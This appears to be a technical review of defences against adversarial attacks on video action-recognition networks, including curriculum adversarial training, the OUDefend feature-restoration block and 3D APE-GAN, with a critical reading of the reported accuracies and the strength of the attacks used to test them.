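There is little evidence from images that a curriculum helps on its own. Cai and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified only if the network resisted every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack and black-box attacks. By this measure, a ResNet-50 trained with the basic curriculum scored 0% on SVHN and 41.1% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary adversarial training scored 45.4%.

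One reason was that the network forgot earlier lessons. On SVHN, it reached nearly 100% accuracy under six-step PGD after the seven-step lesson, but fell below 10% under the same attack after the nine-step lesson. Cai and colleagues then filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from every lesson so far. This fixed the forgetting, but the network still failed against attacks with more steps than it had trained on, and its CIFAR-10 score fell to 2.9%.

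Their last addition was to round each pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying an image, which raised the score from 2.9% to 65.9%. Some of this improvement may be gradient masking, because rounding blocks gradients and the attacks they list do not include BPDA. The levels are also about 16 pixel values apart, so a change of 8 can still push about half the pixels into the next level.

### Accuracy at each budget

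Kinfu and Vidal tested AAT and CAT on UCF-101 with the same PGD attacks they used on their fixed-budget networks. They trained the fixed-budget network in the first row at ε = 8 with a step size of 8. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| AAT, budgets from 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
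| CAT, rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| CAT, falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Rising CAT is the most robust at every budget, including ε = 15, which none of the networks trained on. Its clean accuracy is only 3 points lower than that of fixed-budget training. AAT is also more robust than fixed-budget training from ε = 8 upwards, but it is slightly less robust at ε = 4 and almost 10 points less accurate on clean videos.

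CAT's training reached 12, while the fixed-budget network was trained on attacks no larger than 8, but this difference cannot be the only reason CAT wins at 12 and 15. A network that Kinfu and Vidal trained at a constant 12 scored only 13.5% at ε = 12 and 34.3% on clean videos, 7.5 and 26.8 points below rising CAT. If CAT spent equal time at the same seven budgets that AAT used, its average training budget was 6, lower than that of either fixed-budget network.

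The contribution of AAT's adaptive part is less clear. Kinfu and Vidal mention drawing budgets with equal probability as the naive alternative but report no results for it, so AAT's advantage at large budgets could come entirely from training on a mixture of budgets. CAT also beats AAT in every column without the computationally intensive updates, so there is no obvious reason to prefer AAT for ℓ∞ attacks.

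The test set has 3,783 videos, so chance in which videos were chosen can't explain gaps of five points or more. But Kinfu and Vidal report one figure per method and no spread across training runs, so the smaller gaps between AAT and CAT (2.3 points at ε = 12 and 1.2 at ε = 15) could reverse in another run.

The table's other weakness is that all the attacks are PGD, which can miss adversarial videos that another attack would find. In an extreme case on SVHN, a network that Cai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on ten-step PGD scored 88% under ten steps, 9% under 50 and 5% under 100. AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack would be a useful check on CAT.

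### Why the order matters

Rising and falling CAT cover the same range of budgets, so the 17.7-point gap between them at ε = 8 comes from the order of the budgets. The order probably matters for two reasons, one at the start of training and one at the end.

The falling schedule ends with weak attacks and then unaltered videos, so the network may forget what it learned about strong attacks, much as Cai and colleagues' networks did. But forgetting cannot explain why its clean accuracy, 47.8%, is the lowest in the table, because a network that finishes training on unaltered videos should do well on them. Starting at 12 seems to have caused harm that the easier stages only partly reversed.

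Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why a large budget at the start could do this. Their argument is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score w·x from the input x and its weights w. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation within ε lowers the score for the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss under attack is

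$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1)\big)$$

Larger weights separate the classes better, but they also let the same perturbation change the classifier's output more. Once ε is large enough, the second effect outweighs the first for every choice of w, so the best weights are all zero and the classifier gives the same output for every input. With two equally common classes, this happens when ε reaches half the largest difference between the classes' average values at any pixel. For example, if the two averages never differ by more than 16, training with ε = 8 is enough to produce this useless classifier.

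Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with more classes. The proof does not cover deep networks, which can use information beyond average pixel values, but the group's CIFAR-10 experiments show related behaviour. During the first 2,000 weight updates, networks trained at large budgets had small gradients and stayed close to their starting weights, while those trained at small budgets quickly moved away and improved. At the end of training, however, it was the large-budget networks that had large gradients and had not settled.

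Their remedy is to warm up the budget. In the linear version, the budget in epoch d of a warm-up lasting D epochs is

$$\epsilon(d) = (\epsilon_{max}-\epsilon_{min})\,\frac{d}{D}+\epsilon_{min}$$

clipped to stay between 0 and the target budget. A negative minimum gives some epochs of clean training first, and a maximum above the target lets the budget reach the target early and stay there.

On CIFAR-10 with a target of 8/255, linear warm-up lowered a ResNet-18's error under a 100-step attack with automatic step sizes from 57.3% to 55.7%. VGG's error under that attack fell by only 0.4 points, although its error on clean images fell from 28.3% to 23.6%. These gains are much smaller than CAT's 7.5-point lead over constant training at ε = 12.

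The difference may come partly from the baseline. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, warm-up also made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Kinfu and Vidal's constant run at 12 may have used an unsuitable learning rate, in which case better tuning would narrow CAT's lead. Their network was also pretrained on Kinetics-700, so training it was not quite the same problem as training from random weights.

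AAT mixes large and small budgets throughout training, so it finishes on strong attacks but doesn't start on weak ones. At ε = 8, it scores 3.5 points below rising CAT and 14.2 above falling CAT. This suggests that finishing on strong attacks matters more for robustness than starting on weak ones, although the comparison is imperfect because AAT is weighted toward large budgets. A schedule that rises from 0 to 12 and then mixes all the budgets would be a natural next test.

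### The gap between training and validation accuracy

During CAT, accuracy on the training videos increasingly exceeds accuracy on the validation videos. Kinfu and Vidal attribute this widening gap to stronger attacks. The network overfits, so some of what it learns about resisting attacks applies only to the videos it trained on, and UCF-101 has just 9,537 training videos.

It is less clear whether the stronger attacks are the cause, because CAT raises the attack budget as training goes on. Adversarial training tends to overfit over time even when the attack stays the same. In Cai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with ordinary adversarial training at a fixed strength, accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then declined, while accuracy on training images kept rising. Separating the two causes would require the same curves for a fixed-budget run of the same length. If time is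 the main cause, stopping earlier or using more videos would help more than a different schedule.

### AAT with several attack types

AAT can also use the same rule to draw from a list of attack types. The rule matters more here, because no type includes all the others and the highest loss can move from one type to another as the network learns. But the rule still cannot distinguish a type on which the network could improve from one that will stay difficult, since both produce a high loss.

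Kinfu and Vidal trained on four types of attack. Two were frame saliency attacks, one single-pass and one iterative. The third, masked PGD, runs ℓ∞ PGD inside a randomly placed patch that covers a fixed fraction r of each frame's area, so the patch's sides are √r times the frame's. The fourth runs PGD on a border around the frame. They used the flickering attack, which shifts the colour of whole frames, only for testing. The table gives average accuracy (%) over three settings of each attack, on 100 UCF-101 videos.

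| Attack | No defence | Video compression | AAT over four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean videos) | 93.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Saliency, one pass | 0.0 | 48.6 | 74.4 |
| Saliency, iterative | 0.0 | 50.0 | 74.9 |
| Masked PGD | 7.0 | 7.0 | 67.5 |
| Border | 0.0 | 10.0 | 80.2 |
| Flickering (held out) | 42.3 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

AAT greatly improves accuracy on the four attack types it trained on and barely lowers accuracy on clean videos, whereas AAT over budgets had a clean accuracy of 54.5%. This is probably because three of the four attacks change only some frames or part of each frame, and none is PGD on the whole clip. Kinfu and Vidal don't report the network's accuracy under whole-clip PGD. The network that Lo and Patel trained only on occlusion kept 12.5% accuracy under PGD, so the AAT network may have a similar weakness.

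The flickering result is the only evidence on unseen attacks. Accuracy rises from 42.3% with no defence to 53.1% with AAT, so training on patches, borders and single frames may offer some protection against an attack that covers whole frames. With 100 videos, though, a gain of 10.8 points is close to what chance could produce. To be unlikely by chance, the gain would have to exceed about 10.7 points if AAT and no defence gave different results on 30 of the videos, or 12.4 points if they differed on 40.

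Even the number of tests behind the 53.1% is uncertain. Averaging three accuracies on the same 100 videos should give a whole number of correct predictions out of 300, but 53.1% would be 159.3. The undefended figures fit this pattern, but AAT's scores under attack do not, so Kinfu and Vidal may have averaged them over more runs or different videos.

The flickering attack was also fairly weak. It left the undefended network with 42.3% accuracy, whereas Pony and colleagues' version fooled I3D on every video when they fitted a separate pattern to each one. Flickering has no fixed budget and trades success against visibility, so its strength depends on how the tester weights the two. A stronger flicker might remove the gain.

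Results on one held-out attack type are weak evidence about robustness to others, such as style transfer or perturbations crafted on another network. The experiment also doesn't include a comparison network trained on the four types with equal probability, so it can't show whether the adaptive rule caused any of the improvement.

### Other schedules for video

In later work on video, *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust* (Kim, Gowda and colleagues, 2024) made training harder over time with geometric transformations instead of pixel perturbations. The method uses gradients to find the shift, rotation, shear and scaling that most confuse the classifier. The usual schedule began with 20 epochs of unaltered videos and 20 of randomly transformed ones, after which the search for damaging transformations became more aggressive.

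Kim and colleagues tested robustness to natural differences between datasets, not to attacks. For example, they trained on clips from UCF-101 and tested on the matching classes of Kinetics-400. Across three architectures and four pairs of datasets, the schedule beat the same method without it in 10 of 12 comparisons, always by less than a point, and was more than a point worse in the other two. Starting with easy examples seems to matter much less here than in CAT, perhaps because small geometric changes never make the task hard enough to disrupt training.

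Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, trained networks that use both picture and sound on a cyclic schedule. Each cycle starts with easy settings and raises the share of the clip used to craft the attack, the number of attack steps, and the dropout rate in the layer that combines picture and sound. To save computation, the attack computes one perturbation from a sample of frames in each short segment and applies it to the whole segment.

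On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of 10-second clips in 27 classes, the full method was on average 2.28% more robust than the next best defence under the team's own strongest attack. That figure reflects the combined effect of the less compute-intensive attack and the schedule, so it does not show how much the schedule contributed.

Video anomaly detection offers a practical reason to start with clean training. The task is to find the frames in which something unusual happens, but training videos are often labeled only by whether they contain such a frame. A common solution is to score every frame and train on the highest score. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) points out that this weakens the attack used in training, because the gradient passes only through the top-scoring frame and the other frames are left almost unchanged. An attacker at test time can perturb every frame.

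Their method first trains the detector on clean videos and uses it to label short chunks of the anomalous training videos. Adversarial training then attacks every chunk and also uses synthetic anomalies whose exact positions are known. Because the clean phase is meant to supply missing labels, the results don't show whether an easy start helps a classifier that already has them.

A schedule can also set a different budget for each example. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by sorting the images in each batch into four groups by the network's confidence. Raising the budget for the least confident images could trigger catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the training attack but suddenly loses robustness to stronger ones. Raising it for the most confident images slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered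 accuracy on clean images.

AAT tends to do the opposite. It draws large budgets more often when the network does badly on them, and it gives every video in a batch the same budget, regardless of how hard each video already is. The image experiments used fast adversarial training, which is especially prone to this kind of collapse, so multi-step training on video may tolerate large budgets better. The image experiments still suggest trying the reverse of AAT's rule on video, with larger budgets only for clips that the network already classifies confidently.

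## OUDefend: restoring features inside the network

AAT and CAT vary the training attack but not the network. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo and colleagues instead add OUDefend, a small block of layers, after a middle stage of the classifier. The block is meant to remove the effect of a perturbation from the features at that stage, and it does not alter the input frames. It trains together with the classifier on attacked videos, so OUDefend supplements adversarial training.

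"Restoration" describes the block's aim more than how it is trained. The loss measures only classification error and does not compare the restored features with those of the clean video. The block could therefore help in another way, such as by adding network capacity, which adversarial training tends to need.

### Feature denoising in image classifiers

The idea of cleaning features comes from image classification. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the feature maps of clean and attacked photographs. A feature map is a grid of values that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. The strong values lay mostly on the object in clean photographs, but also appeared across the background in attacked ones. A perturbation that is tiny in the pixels grows from layer to layer and can overwhelm the real signal in the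 middle of the network.

Their remedy is a block that averages the noise away. The best version uses non-local means, which replaces the feature x at position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight f is large when the features at i and j are similar, and C(x) scales the weights so they add up to one. Noise tends to cancel in the average, but averaging may also remove some of the signal. The block therefore passes the average through a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features through a residual connection. Training failed without the residual connection, and removing the convolution lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%.

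Xie and colleagues added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet, with each pixel value changed by at most 16. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under ten-step PGD and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000-step PGD, even though the attacker could compute gradients through them. A control block with the 1 × 1 convolution but no averaging did worse than every version with a denoising filter, so the extra layers alone do not explain the gain.

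### Undercomplete and overcomplete representations

Lo and colleagues replaced the averaging with a small learned network. Networks that clean up images usually have an encoder, which shrinks the feature maps by pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small square), and a decoder, which enlarges them again. The representation in the middle is called *undercomplete* because it has fewer positions than the input. Each position summarises a wide area, which captures context but loses detail.

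An *overcomplete* network instead enlarges the maps by interpolation in its encoder and shrinks them back in its decoder. The term comes from signal processing, where an overcomplete dictionary contains more basic patterns than the signal has samples. The extra patterns allow a more flexible description of the signal, which tends to be more robust to noise.

The difference shows up in the receptive field, the area of the input that can affect one value in a later layer. Valanarasu, Sindagi and colleagues (2020), in *KiU-Net*, used both designs side by side to outline structures in medical scans. The journal version of *KiU-Net* gives the area covered by a k × k filter in the i-th layer as

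$$RF_i^{\text{under}} = 2^{2(i-1)}\,k^2, \qquad RF_i^{\text{over}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2(i-1)} k^2$$

when each pooling or upsampling layer changes the height and width by a factor of two. With 3 × 3 filters, the areas over three layers are 9, 36 and 144 in the undercomplete network, and 9, 2.25 and 0.56 in the overcomplete one.

These formulas deliberately omit the widening caused by the convolutions. Each third-layer value depends on several second-layer values, each of which depends on several first-layer values, so an overcomplete network's receptive field doesn't actually shrink. Counting the convolutions, its width grows from 3 to 4 to about 4.5 positions, plus a little for the interpolation, compared with 3 to 8 to 18 in the undercomplete network. The overcomplete network's receptive field stays almost constant, which is enough to support the argument that it preserves local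 detail.

In OUDefend, however, these layers receive a feature map rather than an image. The block sits after conv4, the fourth of five stages in a 3D ResNet-18. In the standard version of that network, the earlier stages have by then reduced a 112 × 112 pixel frame to a 7 × 7 grid. Each position in the grid can in principle draw on the whole frame, although nearby pixels usually count most. Enlarging this grid cannot recover detail that earlier layers have discarded, so the overcomplete branch can at most avoid losing more.

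### Inside the block

All the convolutions in the block are three-dimensional, so they cover time as well as height and width. The features pass through it as follows:

1. A 1 × 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels to save computation.
2. The overcomplete branch applies three 3 × 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by upsampling, and then three more, each followed by max-pooling. Skip connections carry features from the first half of the branch directly to the second. Each has its own 1 × 1 × 1 convolution, which learns what to pass on.
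3. The undercomplete branch takes the same reduced features through just two layers, one that shrinks the maps and one that enlarges them. A 1 × 1 × 1 convolution at its end adjusts how much this branch contributes.
4. The block fuses the two outputs, and another 1 × 1 × 1 convolution brings back the original number of channels.
5. A last 1 × 1 × 1 convolution and a residual connection combine the restored features with the original ones, as in the image method.

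The block adds 0.6 million parameters to the network's 33.0 million, an increase of 1.8%. It may increase computation by a larger proportion. If each upsampling step doubles the height and width, as in KiU-Net, the maps have 64 times as many positions after the third step as at the start. Lo and colleagues report no timings.

### Results on UCF-101

Lo and colleagues compared OUDefend with plain adversarial training of the same 3D ResNet-18, and with two video versions of Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks. One version uses 3D operations, and the other applies the original 2D operations to each frame separately. The six attacks are the ones that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to between 0.16% and 7.19%. Figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

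| Attack in training and testing | Plain AT | Denoising, 3D | Denoising, per frame | OUDefend | OUDefend minus plain AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.90 | 70.82 | 69.47 | 77.90 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 33.94 | 31.48 | 30.19 | 34.18 | 0.24 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 35.05 | 33.25 | 32.65 | 35.32 | 0.27 |
| MultAV | 47.00 | 42.69 | 41.87 | 47.63 | 0.63 |
| Rectangular occlusion | 41.29 | 37.59 | 38.22 | 42.00 | 0.71 |
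| Adversarial framing | 74.81 | 58.87 | 58.74 | 81.76 | 6.95 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 55.99 | 49.14 | 49.14 | 56.25 | 0.26 |
| Average of the six attacks | 48.01 | 42.17 | 41.80 | 49.52 | 1.51 |

Each row covers a different set of networks, and each network was tested on the same attack it was trained on. OUDefend's 49.52% is therefore an average across six networks.

The first row shows networks trained and tested on clean videos, so "plain AT" there means the undefended network. Lo and colleagues don't report how well the adversarially trained networks classify clean videos. Adversarial training could reduce that accuracy considerably, since PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Lo and Patel's larger network by about 10 points.

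OUDefend has the highest accuracy in every row, but the framing attack accounts for more than three quarters of its total lead over plain adversarial training. On the other five attacks, its lead averages 0.42 points.

### Whether the small gains exceed chance

Under ℓ∞ PGD, the accuracies in the table correspond to 1,284 correct answers on the 3,783 UCF-101 test videos for plain adversarial training and 1,293 for OUDefend. This nine-video difference is well within the standard error, which is about 0.8 points, or 29 videos, for an accuracy near 34% on this test set.

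Testing both networks on the same videos makes a small lead easier to distinguish from chance, but a lead of nine videos would be unlikely by chance only if the networks gave different results on 21 videos or fewer. Two separately trained networks probably differ on far more. If they differed on 5% of the test set, a lead would have to reach about 27 videos, or 0.7 points, to be unlikely by chance. The lead is 27 videos under occlusion and 24 under MultAV.

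OUDefend is ahead on all six attacks, which is some evidence of a small real benefit. If the block made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, it would lead on all six once in 64 times. But Lo and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread across training runs, and they don't say whether they used the test videos to choose the block's design or position. If they did, a consistent small lead would be less surprising.

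### The gain on framing

The framing gain of 263 videos is much too large for sampling error to explain. The framing attack seems relatively easy to learn to resist, because it always changes the same 10-pixel border, whereas the occluding rectangle moves from frame to frame. Plain adversarial training already keeps 74.81% accuracy against framing.

But 81.76% is strange, because it is higher than the 77.90% that OUDefend scores when trained and tested on clean videos. An attacker can always leave the border unchanged, so no network can score higher under a competent attack than on clean videos. Either the OUDefend network trained on framing classifies at least 81.76% of clean videos correctly, or the attack failed on some videos that the network would have misclassified without it.

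In Lo and Patel's experiments, training a 3D ResNeXt-101 on attacked borders lowered its clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.6%, and the network scored 80.5% under framing. Clean accuracy might have risen instead, because attacked borders could act as data augmentation, which can help on a dataset as small as UCF-101. The clean accuracy of the framing-trained OUDefend network would be a useful check, because a figure below 81.76% would prove that the attack was too weak.

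Lo and colleagues' conference slides give different framing scores, 55.99% for plain adversarial training and 56.25% for OUDefend, which would reduce the lead to 0.26 points. These are the paper's salt-and-pepper scores, and the averages on the slides fit only the paper's framing scores, so the slides probably contain a copying error. In a conference tutorial, *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video*, Lo (2021) compared OUDefend with plain adversarial training only on the five attacks other than framing. The largest lead in that comparison is 0.71 points.

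Lo and colleagues also show feature maps in which OUDefend's values are almost zero near the attacked border, where the undefended network's values are strongest. These maps are consistent with the defended network ignoring the border. However, the undefended network also had no adversarial training, so the difference could come from the block, the training or both. The maps also come from a version with the block after conv2, where the feature maps are finer, not the conv4 version that produced the table.

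### Why denoising blocks did worse on video

Both video versions of feature denoising scored below plain adversarial training against all six attacks. The 3D version was 2.46 points lower under ℓ∞ PGD and 15.94 points lower under framing. Lo and colleagues conclude that classical image denoising does not suit video networks and may degrade their features.

The clean results suggest there may be another problem. Adding the denoising blocks lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points even when the networks were trained and tested on clean videos. Xie and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, the same kind of block changed a ResNet-152's clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than 0.2 points. Averaging over positions may be more harmful in video, but the drop could also come from the training recipe. If the video network started from pretrained weights, as Lo and Patel's did, adding four blocks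 would have disturbed its features at four depths, and UCF-101 has few videos with which to retrain it.

The denoising networks also had more blocks. They had blocks after conv2, conv3, conv4 and conv5, while OUDefend had one after conv4. (According to the slides, OUDefend blocks go after each residual block, but the paper specifies conv4.) A single denoising block after conv4 would be a fairer comparison, and it might do little harm. The results show that this transfer of the method from images to video failed, but they are weaker evidence against feature denoising on video in general.

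### The ablation

To test whether the overcomplete branch matters, Lo and colleagues removed it and trained the rest against ℓ∞ PGD. Accuracy fell from 34.18% to 33.15%, below the 33.94% of plain adversarial training, so the undercomplete branch alone did not help. These gaps are small too. The full block beats the version without the overcomplete branch by 39 videos, which could be due to chance if the two networks' predictions differed on more than about 10% of the test set.

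The opposite experiment, with only the overcomplete branch, is missing and would be informative because this branch did badly by itself in KiU-Net. On ultrasound scans of newborns' brains, Valanarasu and colleagues reported Dice scores (100 means the predicted and true outlines overlap perfectly) of 82.79 for the undercomplete network, 56.04 for the overcomplete one and 84.80 for a simple combination of the two. The overcomplete network captured edges well but missed the larger structures. OUDefend gives six layers to the overcomplete branch and two to the undercomplete one, although recognising an action probably depends less on exact edges than outlining a small part of the brain does.

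Lo and colleagues also didn't compare OUDefend with a plain block of similar size, the kind of control that Xie and colleagues used. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether OUDefend's small gains come from the overcomplete design or from the extra layers.

### Attack strength and unseen attacks

Every attack in the comparison took five steps, in both training and testing. For ℓ∞ PGD, this is just enough to reach the perturbation limit of 4/255. More steps can find much more effective perturbations within the same limit. The accuracy of Xie and colleagues' denoising network fell from 55.7% under ten steps to 45.5% under 100 and 42.6% under 2,000. It still led plain adversarial training by 3.4 points, so a longer attack doesn't necessarily change which method is ahead. But OUDefend's lead under ℓ∞ PGD is less than a tenth as large, and a stronger attack could easily reverse it.

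Another problem with the ℓ2 attack is that its step size is only 1, while its budget is 160. If each step has an ℓ2 length of 1, as in standard ℓ2 PGD, five steps can move a video by at most 5, so the attack never comes near its limit unless it starts from a random point far from the original. Lo and colleagues may measure the step differently, but either way, 35.32% is not good evidence of robustness to every ℓ2 perturbation of size 160.

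*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) criticises Lo and Patel for testing their defence only on weak attacks, a criticism Kinfu and Vidal also make. It applies at least as much to OUDefend, because the OUDefend paper has no tests against attacks with more steps or larger budgets.

The results also don't cover attacks that a network was not trained on. This is a serious gap, because Lo and Patel's PGD-trained network had almost no protection against framing. An OUDefend network trained on PGD might do better, or it might fail in the same way. Testing each of the six networks on all six attacks would have answered the question without further training.

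### What the attacker knew

Lo and colleagues tested OUDefend with attack settings from Lo and Patel, who ran the attacks with full knowledge of the network, so the tests were not limited to black-box attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues later write that researchers had tested some earlier video defences only in a black-box setting. They introduce OUDefend in the next sentence, but the remark refers to earlier methods based on temporal consistency. Lo and colleagues make the same criticism of those methods.

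The accuracies also suggest that the attacks were white-box. In Lo and Patel's black-box test, perturbations crafted on another network hardly fooled Lo and Patel's defence, whereas PGD cut OUDefend's accuracy to 34.18%. Because the block is part of the classifier, plain PGD is already an adaptive attack. The weakness of the evidence is that PGD ran for only five steps, not that the attacker knew too little about the defence.

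Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) make a different mistake in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*. They list OUDefend among the defences that need neither adversarial videos in advance nor retraining of the classifier. OUDefend needs both, so adding it to an existing classifier requires training the whole network again on attacked videos.

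## Restoring the video before it is classified

Unlike OUDefend, some restorers run as a separate step P in front of the classifier, so the system computes F(P(X)). The classifier keeps its weights, and one restorer can in principle work with several classifiers.

This arrangement is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about P and can run PGD on F(P(X)) to search for a perturbation that survives restoration. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) describes three image restorers that failed this way. It reports that PGD through the restorer and classifier together always beat one of them, a denoiser trained on a fixed set of attacked images.

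Removing most of a perturbation may not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) applied image denoisers to the perturbation alone, so that they could not damage the picture. Robustness was still unsatisfactory after the denoisers removed most of the perturbation.

### Compression and defence patterns

The simplest way to restore a video is to compress it. JPEG compression removes fine detail that viewers hardly notice, including part of the perturbation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves too much of the perturbation. Attackers can also craft images that still fool the classifier after JPEG compression.

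On video, JPEG compression gives almost no protection against PGD. Jiang and colleagues attacked two classifiers with ten-step PGD at 4/255, using about 100 videos per dataset. On UCF-101, a non-local network had 8.9% accuracy both with and without JPEG, while SlowFast's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 8.9% with it. On Kinetics-400, accuracy changed by at most two points. JPEG failed even though the attacks did not account for it. Accuracy on clean videos stayed at 97% or above, which suggests the compression was mild.

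In Kinfu and Vidal's tests, video compression helped against frame saliency attacks but not against masked PGD. The saliency attacks make a single pass or stop as soon as the label changes, so they may leave the video only just misclassified. If so, a small disturbance can restore the correct label.

Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2021) adapted compression to video in *Defense for adversarial videos by self-adaptive JPEG compression and optical texture*. Their method estimates the moving foreground object and chooses the JPEG quality based on that estimate. It then uses optical flow to build an "optical texture" of fine detail and edits the brightness of each frame with it. Jiang and colleagues write that the method's performance drops sharply under adaptive attacks, but they didn't test it in their own experiments.

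Lee and Ro (2024), in *Defending Video Recognition Model Against Adversarial Perturbations via Defense Patterns*, add a defence pattern d to the video X instead of removing anything from it. They generate d with a trained classifier and then classify X + d. The pattern is meant to push an attacked video back towards its correct class, and the classifier needs no retraining. If d is the same for every video, though, an adaptive attack is easy because the attacker can run ordinary PGD and add d before computing each gradient.

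Tang and colleagues reproduced the defence and tested it against five black-box attacks, including their own FeatureFool. Between 34% and 68% of the attacked videos still fooled C3D or I3D. FeatureFool was the hardest to stop. It succeeded on 64% to 68% of videos, compared with 70% to 74% without a defence. If both ranges refer to the same 100 videos per dataset, the patterns prevented only five to eight successful attacks in each dataset.

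### How 3D APE-GAN learns to restore

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trained an image restorer as a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks with opposing goals. The generator turns an attacked image into a cleaned one, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's output from clean originals. Shen and colleagues trained the pair on images attacked with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the generator cut the classifier's error rate under a much stronger optimisation attack from 100% to 30.5%.

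Kinfu and Vidal extended the method to whole clips. Training 3D APE-GAN repeats four steps:

1. Compute a perturbation δ̂ for a training video X.
2. Pass X + δ̂ through the generator G to get a restored video.
3. Hold the generator fixed and update the discriminator D to separate X from the restored video.
4. Hold the discriminator fixed and update the generator to bring its output closer to X and harder for D to recognise as restored.

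The generator minimises a weighted sum of two losses, averaged over the training videos:

$$\gamma_1\,\frac{1}{TWH}\,\big\|X-G(X+\hat{\delta})\big\|^2\;-\;\gamma_2\,\log D\big(G(X+\hat{\delta})\big)$$

The first term is the mean squared error between the restored and original pixels. Used alone, it tends to produce blurry frames, because a blurred average keeps the error low when the fine detail is uncertain. The second term, the adversarial loss, is small when the discriminator gives the restored video a high probability of being an original, so it pushes the generator towards realistic frames. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ balance the two terms.

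The discriminator maximises log D(X) − log D(G(X + δ̂)). Neither objective contains the classifier's loss, so the generator learns what clean video looks like without learning which details matter for recognising an action. The classifier is used only to compute the attack. As Kinfu and Vidal write the formula, the attack maximises the loss of F(G(X + δ)), so it depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

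### From a frozen generator to joint training

In its basic form, 3D APE-GAN cleans videos for a classifier trained only on unaltered ones. Kinfu and Vidal then describe two ways to combine it with adversarial training. One freezes the trained generator and updates only the classifier:

$$\min_{\theta_F}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(F(G(X+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

One variant freezes the generator and retrains the classifier, which lets the classifier adapt to whatever the generator fails to remove or distorts. The other, generative adversarial training (GAT), trains the generator, discriminator and classifier together. It adds the classification loss on the restored video to the two GAN losses, so the generator also learns to preserve the information the classifier uses. GAT loses the main advantage of a separate restorer, which is that the classifier can stay unchanged.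 Kinfu and Vidal report results for GAT and for the basic form, but not for the frozen generator with a retrained classifier.

The table gives accuracies (%) on UCF-101. The PGD attacks use the loss-maximising step size.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| CAT, rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
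| 3D APE-GAN, rising from 0 to 12 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| GAT, fixed budget of 8 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 56.6 | 51.3 |

At ε = 8, accuracy rises from 29.2% with CAT to 59.8% with 3D APE-GAN and 63.8% with GAT. Clean accuracy is also about 20 points higher than with CAT. GAT's four-point lead over 3D APE-GAN could come from joint training or from the different budget schedule, because Kinfu and Vidal changed both.

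The comparison with CAT is uneven. Plain PGD is already an adaptive attack on CAT, but the results for 3D APE-GAN and GAT are gray-box, because the generator is a preprocessing step that, as Kinfu and Vidal note, "is not being attacked". Some or all of the 30-point gain could disappear under an attack on both the generator and the classifier. The nearly flat scores at large budgets fit this explanation, since 3D APE-GAN loses only half a point between ε = 12 and ε = 15, although it never trained above 12.

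An adaptive test would have been easy to run. The generator is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so the attacker needs neither BPDA nor EOT, and the training formula already defines the attack to use.

The image version did badly in such a test. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran a standard attack through APE-GAN's generator and the classifier together. The attack succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The defence raised the average ℓ2 perturbation needed from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10, but only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST. The attack also made the generator move the images further from the originals, from an average distance of 4.3 before restoration to 5.8 after it.

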